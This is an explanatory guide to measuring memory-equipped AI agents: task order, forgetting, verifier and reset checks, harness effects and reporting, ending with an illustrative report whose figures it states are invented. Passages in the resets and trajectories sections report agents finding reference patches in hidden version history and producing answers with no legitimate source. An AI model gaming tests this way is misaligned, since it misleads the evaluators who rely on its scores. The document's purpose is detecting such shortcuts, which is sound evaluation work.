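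Wang and colleagues compared how models played with no written strategy, with a strategy written from the rules alone, and with one written after five games. In Twenty Questions, where a higher score means finding the word sooner, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.264 with no strategy, 0.137 with the rules-only strategy and 0.281 with the experience-based one. The experience-based strategy more than doubled the rules-only score, but mostly because the rules-only strategy had made performance worse. Compared with using no strategy, it improved the score by only 6%.

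Relative improvements can mislead. In the other game, Claude's reported 25% improvement was a rise in its win rate from 12.5% to 15.6%, or one extra win in 32 games. All eight people who played Twenty Questions did better than Claude over 20 games, but much stronger models have since replaced the ones tested, so the comparison with people is out of date.

### Task order

Task order affects an agent with memory but should make almost no difference to one without it. *Speculate with Memory* (2026) tests this with a system that predicts what will happen next in an agent's run. Without memory, the system's accuracy on each of six benchmarks varied by at most 1.6 points across three task orders. With memory, its accuracy in a simulated household ranged from 38.0% when similar tasks were grouped together to 42.4% when the tasks were shuffled.

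Wei and colleagues found a larger effect. An agent that looked up similar past tasks succeeded 57% of the time when the tasks were ordered from easy to hard, and 69% when they were ordered from hard to easy. The researchers suggest that solutions to hard tasks transfer better. Easy tasks may also benefit more from a full memory, and the memory is fuller when they come last.

Task order can change which agent looks best. *PATH-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran the LifelongAgentBench tasks in two orders and got different rankings of the same agents. A ranking from a benchmark with one fixed order, such as the Continual Learning Exam, may therefore not hold in another order. Unless the real order of work is known, evaluators should draw a new random order for each repetition and give every agent the same set of orders.

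### Forgetting

An agent may do well on a task, learn from other tasks, and then do worse on the first one. Measuring this requires retesting the agent on old tasks, but retesting it on all of them would take many extra runs. Yang and colleagues instead retested the agent on one task, the probe, throughout each sequence, without letting it store anything from that task.

The first probe score, $p_1$, comes before any experience. The second, $p_2$, comes after five warm-up tasks chosen to help. The later scores come after every 6 to 12 of the 100 tasks that follow. Averaging over these later scores $p_i$,

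$$\text{forward transfer} = \text{mean of } (p_i-p_1), \qquad \text{forgetting} = \text{mean of } \max(0,\,p_2-p_i).$$

Backward transfer is the mean of $\max(0,\,p_i-p_2)$, which counts only improvements since the warm-up.

Because forgetting includes only drops in score, random variation makes it positive even when there is nothing to forget. Suppose an agent without memory has a 50% chance of passing a probe. Its measured forgetting would average 25 points if each score came from a single run, and about 12 points if each score were the average of five runs. Yang and colleagues report forgetting of roughly 5 to 18 points on coding tasks, but give no figure for an agent without memory. Subtracting forgetting from backward transfer cancels this bias and leaves the average change since the warm-up.

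Forgetting scores are also hard to compare across histories, because an agent that gained more during the warm-up has more to lose. Yang and colleagues built some sequences mainly from tasks that tend to help with the probe and others mainly from tasks that tend to interfere. An agent that looked up similar past work had a forgetting score of 11.5 points after the helpful histories and 18.1 after the interfering ones. But the formulas and published averages imply that it had gained 6 points during the warm-up in the helpful histories and 20 in the interfering ones. It ended 0.7 points above its first probe score after the helpful histories and 5.1 points above it after the interfering ones, so the higher forgetting score doesn't show that interfering tasks left the agent worse off.

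Without memory, the model averaged 70.2% on the coding sequences with mostly helpful histories. The eight memory methods, which all used the same model, averaged between 65.6% and 73.9%. Four of them did worse than no memory with both types of history. AutoSkill, the best method on coding, did slightly worse than no memory on tool-use tasks.

### Ceiling effects

An agent that starts near the maximum score has little room to improve. In one of the Learn2Play games, the top human player reached the maximum in every recorded episode, so their learning gain was zero. Yang and colleagues reduced this problem by removing tasks that strong models already solved.

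Tu and colleagues instead used normalised gain, which divides the improvement by the initial failure rate. They found that stronger models improved more, with an average correlation of 0.5 between initial accuracy and normalised gain. But they calculated the gain from the accuracy in the best of up to 20 rounds, chosen after seeing the results, so lucky rounds inflate it.

That inflation is larger for models that start with high scores. A four-point rise due to luck adds 8 points to the normalised gain of a model that starts at 50%, and 40 points if the model starts at 90%. Scores vary less near 100%, but not by enough to cancel the difference. Choosing the round in advance would remove this bias.

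### When agents learn the wrong lesson

Experience can also lead an agent to adopt a rule that limits its later performance. In one Learn2Play game, players combine stones to make more valuable gems, and the maximum score is 791. An agent using EvoTest tried to combine jade with opal and failed. It then added an instruction to its prompt never to combine stones of that level or the next, although it hadn't tried the other combinations. Its scores over five episodes were 46, 81, 83, 83 and 83. The learning gain is positive, but the instruction kept the agent from finding anything better.

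Full records keep the evidence that the agent needs to correct such a rule, but the agent may still not correct it. In the same game, Opus 5 in OpenCode had access to its earlier episodes, but it also concluded from a failed combination that it should never try others of that kind. It then kept repeating a plan worth 426 points.

Failed attempts can also mislead an agent that looks them up later. When Wei and colleagues stored failures as well as successes, the success rate of a Gemini 2.5 Flash agent on household tasks fell from 59% to 25%. Storing only successes avoids this, but it requires a reliable verifier, which many deployed agents don't have.

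Even a correct record can hurt performance when an agent retrieves it for the wrong kind of task. *LifeMem* (2026) describes an agent that faced a new kind of fact-checking task and retrieved trajectories from a benchmark of software tools. The actions in those trajectories didn't exist in the new task, and the agent failed. A test sequence with only one kind of task would not reveal this problem.

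False feedback is another source of bad lessons. Tu and colleagues told models that every answer was correct, whether or not it was. With this feedback, o4-mini's best-round accuracy on a mathematics competition was 73.3%, compared with 91.1% when it used its own critiques. The difference was smaller for GPT-5 mini, which scored 90.0% with the false feedback and 93.3% with its own critiques.

To test whether a particular lesson is harmful, an evaluator can save the agent's memory before a late task, then run the task from that saved copy several times with the lesson and several times without it. Every run starts from the same experience, so a consistent difference in success shows the lesson's effect.

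## Checking the test and reporting its results

A fault in the test can look like a property of the agent. If files survive from one run to the next, later runs may succeed more often, as if the agent were learning. If the verifier is unreliable, a consistent agent looks erratic. It makes sense to start with the checks that need no model calls, because they are cheap and a fault they reveal could invalidate the later results.

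### Run the reference solution

The evaluator runs a reference solution, a known correct answer to the task, several times in the same environment and with the same verifier as the agent's work. If it ever fails, the fault lies in the task, the environment or the verifier, and agents will sometimes fail for the same reason. If the reference solution passes 95% of the time, even a perfect agent is limited to a pass^5 of 77% on that task.

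If the reference solution for each of 100 tasks passes all ten runs, the 95% upper bound on the average failure rate is 0.3%, although any single task could still fail up to 26% of the time. Environments also change when outside software does, so the evaluator should repeat the check at the end.

*When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) adds checks for wrong answers. The test must fail an agent that does nothing or that states the right answer without making the required changes, and it must pass a correct answer in another accepted format.

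A broken task usually shows up in the results as one that every agent fails, or that strong agents fail more often than weak ones. Anthropic describes such a case on CORE-Bench, where Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42%. The verifier had rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…", some instructions were ambiguous, and some tasks were impossible to reproduce exactly. After Anthropic fixed the faults and used a less restrictive harness, the score rose to 95%. Anthropic doesn't report how much of the gain came from the harness.

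Faulty tasks can lower agents' scores without changing their ranking much. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) reports defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Fixing the defects raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points but left their ranking almost unchanged.

### Confirm the resets

The evaluator should list everything an agent can change, including files, databases, user accounts, background processes, version history and the agent's own memory. To test the reset, the evaluator can plant a distinctive marker in each of these places during one run and search for the markers in the next. In a learning test, only the marker in the agent's memory should survive.

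When a reset has failed, success often rises with run order and the runs get shorter. *No Reset* (2026) reports a pilot on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro in which the container was misconfigured. Agents that worked through the tasks without resets learned to look in the hidden version history, where they found the reference patches, and they reached 100% success by the third task. The problem never appeared when the harness reset the environment before each task. The researchers excluded the pilot from their results.

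Randomising the order of runs makes a rise in scores easier to interpret, because later tasks are then no easier on average than earlier ones. In a learning test, the evaluator compares an agent that keeps its memory with one whose memory is wiped. If the wiped agent's scores rise too, something other than memory is probably carrying over between runs.

A verifier can also change the environment it checks. τ-bench's verifier runs the reference solution in the environment the agent has just used to find the correct final state of the database, and it doesn't restore the agent's version afterwards. This caused no problem in the benchmark's own harness, which used the result of that first check. But Chen's harness graded each finished run again, so the second check compared the reference solution with itself.

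The recorded success rate across 4,320 runs was 94.3%, but it fell to 65.5% when Chen replayed the agents' actions in a clean database. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash dropped from first to third of four models, although its original lead had been too small to be significant. This fault may not produce a trend with run order, but running the do-nothing agent exposes it immediately because that agent passes.

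A documented reset still needs to be tested. *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* (2026) reviewed agent benchmarks and found that the sources for some of them describe a reset procedure but report no check that it restored everything relevant.

### Grade the same output again

Grading a saved output several times separates the verifier's noise from the agent's. Suppose two gradings of one output disagree 4% of the time, while two runs of one task disagree 20% of the time. The variance is half the disagreement rate, so the verifier accounts for 0.02 of the within-task variance of 0.10, or a fifth. A test suite often adds no noise, as on Agents' Last Exam, but a model judge may add some.

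The evaluator should also regrade old outputs whenever the verifier changes. Liu (2026) did this for τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*. One release had changed the success criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks. Regrading 800 saved runs reversed 77 verdicts and changed individual models' scores by −7 to +2.5 points.

On telecom tasks, the regrading software misread the format of four files and rebuilt the environment without the simulated user's tools. Scores fell by 59 to 82 points, but the software still printed a result. A large score change for identical outputs is a clear sign of this kind of fault.

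Every published score should include the version of the verifier. Terminal-Bench's version numbers now indicate whether old results are still usable. If the first number changes, users need to run the agents again. If the second changes, they need to regrade saved outputs, and if only the third changes, they can keep the old scores.

### Decide in advance which failures to exclude

Evaluators need to write the rule for infrastructure faults before they see any scores. Otherwise, they may look harder for excuses when a favoured agent fails. *InfraDev* (2026), a benchmark of work on AI software, excludes harness faults and counts them separately. It scores a missing or unusable patch as zero, because dropping it would reward models that give up.

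Some signs of a fault in the test can also be caused by the agent. Sediqin and colleagues look for exhausted credit, a dead container or a run with no tool calls, but an agent that gives up immediately also makes no tool calls. Running out of memory can likewise be the fault of the test or the agent. Anthropic recommends guaranteeing each task a certain amount of memory and killing the container only at a higher limit. An evaluator who has checked that scores are about the same at both levels can reasonably count a run that exceeds the higher limit as the agent's failure.

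Infrastructure faults tend to come in bursts that affect unrelated tasks, and the affected runs often end early without a verdict. A missing verdict is easy to mistake for a failure. Liu found this mistake on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which compared two harnesses on τ-bench's airline tasks. The verifier ran only when a conversation formally ended, but the Generalist harness often sent a closing message and stopped without formally ending the conversation. The verifier graded 51% of Generalist's runs, compared with 98% for the other harness, and HAL stored the ungraded runs as failures.

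On the 41 tasks that involve the database, grading the missing runs raised Generalist's success rate from 30% to 43% and closed a 13-point gap between the harnesses. Most of the gain came from tasks where the correct outcome was an unchanged database, which an agent can achieve by doing nothing, but the rate also rose from 28% to 33% on tasks that required a change. HAL's maintainers confirmed the fault and added a warning but had not changed the scores by early November 2026. Publishing the share of runs that the verifier graded would have exposed the problem.

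Agent scores are rarely reported with the number of failed, crashed or skipped runs. In *Rollout Cards*, Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026) inspected 50 popular code repositories for training and evaluating agents, and none reported these numbers next to the score.

Replacing a faulty run is better than dropping it, because every task then keeps the same number of runs. But simply rerunning the task doesn't work when runs share memory. *AlphaDiana* (2026), a system for testing agents, turns off automatic retries in that case, because the failed attempt may already have changed the memory. The evaluator can instead restore a copy of the memory from before the fault.

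### Read the trajectories

Before reading trajectories, an evaluator should check that they contain only what the agent did. Liu found that 68% of HAL's 2,334 airline records listed the verifier's actions as the agent's. In 58 of them, the agent had called no tools, yet the record contained the complete correct sequence of actions.

Likely signs of a shortcut include a passing run that is much shorter than others on the same task, a visit to a website that hosts the benchmark, and a correct number that appears without any calculation. Sediqin and colleagues looked for such numbers by tracing each answer to a command's output, an input file or text that the agent typed. On Agents' Last Exam, they found no legitimate source for the answer in 1 of 22 recorded passes for Claude Opus 5 and 10 of 21 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

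The method was tested on correct answers planted in runs it had cleared. It caught 36 of 38 when the answer had no source, but only 2 of 45 when a script had written the answer. A low rate of detected shortcuts may therefore mean that the agent hid them better, intentionally or not.

Trajectories also reveal correct work that the verifier marked as failed. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found errors or ambiguities in 25 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks. Excluding those tasks raised the average pass^5 of 13 agents from 20.8% to 40.0%. These averages imply a pass^5 of less than 2% on the excluded tasks, so the score nearly doubled mainly because the number of tasks halved.

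Kirgis and colleagues began with tasks that nearly every agent failed. This is an efficient way to find unfair failures, but it won't find undeserved passes. Reading a random sample of passes can find those, and it also puts an upper bound on the share of passes with a visible shortcut. If a reader finds no shortcut in 60 sampled passes, the 95% upper bound is about 5%.

### The harness is part of the result

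Changing the harness can greatly change a model's score, as it did for Devstral-2 on SWE-bench. Suppose a model scores 90% in a harness adapted to it and 70% in a standard one. The 90% is relevant to someone who will use the model in the adapted harness, while the 70% is relevant to someone comparing models under the same conditions.

Even a shared harness may suit one model better than another. Evaluators can compare models in one harness or give each model the harness its developer recommends, but they need to say which they did. If they adapt a harness, they should use tasks that aren't in the test, because tuning it on the test tasks would inflate the score.

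Epoch AI reports Terminal-Bench results for each combination of model and harness. The harness version also matters, because an update can change the prompts or tools.

### Models that change during the test

Many agents use a model that a company hosts, and the company may change the model or how it serves the model without changing the name. If a team tests independent retries in October and feedback in November, an update between the two tests will look like an effect of feedback. An update partway through a sequence of tasks will look like learning or forgetting.

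Chen tested the effects of translating an agent's instructions, tool descriptions and error messages. Chen declined to rank the three translations by their effects because the provider offered no fixed model versions and the baseline runs came from a different period.

Teams should use a fixed, dated version of the model where one exists. They should also run all conditions side by side in random order, so that any change affects them about equally.

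To detect changes during an evaluation, a team can rerun a reference agent throughout it with the same harness, prompts, settings and tasks. Two reference agents are better, one using the hosted model and the other using an open-weight model on the team's own machines. If only the agent with the hosted model changes, the cause is probably the model or its service. If both change, the team should check the environment, the verifier or the simulated user.

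A small reference test detects only large changes. With five runs on each of 20 tasks and the variances from Miller's example, a comparison of two dates has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 16 points. With 100 tasks, it has the same chance of detecting a difference of 7 points. If the team finds a change, it should rerun every condition on the new version or report the periods separately.

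### A model report

Suppose a company wants to know whether a coding agent can resolve issues in the company's software. It draws 100 tasks at random from the issues its developers closed last year and runs the agent five times on each. After every failed run, the agent gets one more attempt under each of three conditions. All the figures in this report are invented.

| Item | Report |
|---|---|
| Agent | Dated model version, harness version and all settings; two-hour limit per run |
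| Reset | The harness built a new container and deleted the conversation and memory before each run. Markers planted in 20 runs never reappeared. |
| Verifier | Reference solutions passed all 1,000 runs. An empty patch failed every task. Five regrades of 100 saved outputs gave identical verdicts. |
| Runs and exclusions | The team started 509 runs and replaced 9 under its written rule for infrastructure faults. The verifier graded all 500 remaining runs, including 11 that hit the time limit. |
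| Trajectories | Readers found no shortcuts in 60 random passes and no unfair verdicts in 40 random failures. |
| Model changes | The hosted reference agent passed 64 of 100 runs on the first day and 61 on the last. The open-weight one passed 48 and 50. |
| pass@1 | 59.6% (298 of 500 runs); 95% interval 52% to 68% for similar tasks, 57% to 62% for these 100 |
| pass^5 | 38% (38 tasks passed all five runs); 95% interval 29% to 48% for similar tasks |
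| Success within two attempts | Independent retry 69.0%; revision after a failure notice 70.4%; revision after test output 77.8% |
| Failure notice | "Your last submission failed. Please revise it." |
| Test output | The same notice, plus up to two failed tests with their expected and actual results. Other tests never appeared in the feedback. |
| Cost per solved task | $1.51 with one attempt; $1.89 with an independent retry; $1.97 with a failure notice; $1.88 with test output |

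Five of the nine replacement runs passed. If the company had counted the nine faults as failures instead, pass@1 would have been 58.6%, so excluding them barely affected the result.

The cost per solved task includes the money spent on failures. The 500 first attempts cost $450, and the 202 revisions with test output cost another $283. Dividing the total by the 389 solved tasks gives $1.88. The team should check its totals against the provider's bill, because logging software can count a model call twice. Liu found that reported usage on HAL was exactly double the true amount in 70 of 134 runs and correct in 46. One run listed at $149.98 had cost $74.99.

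Before stating a conclusion, the company has to consider what the test measured. Xuan and colleagues argue that the evidence recorded in an evaluation, and the method used to judge it, limit the claims the score can support. They recommend describing the whole system rather than only the model, along with the starting state, allowed actions, stopping rules, and what the harness resets or keeps.

The company can claim that the agent resolves about 60% of such issues in one run from a clean start in this harness. It can also claim that test output helps more than an independent retry. The difference is 8.8 points, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 13 when the team compares the conditions task by task. The cost per solved task is almost the same.

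The company can't claim that the agent would maintain its own code over months of requests, because every run began with the developers' code and ended after at most two attempts. It also can't promise the 77.8% success rate for new issues that have no tests yet. The relevant figure for those issues is the 59.6% from a single attempt, and someone will have to check each patch.
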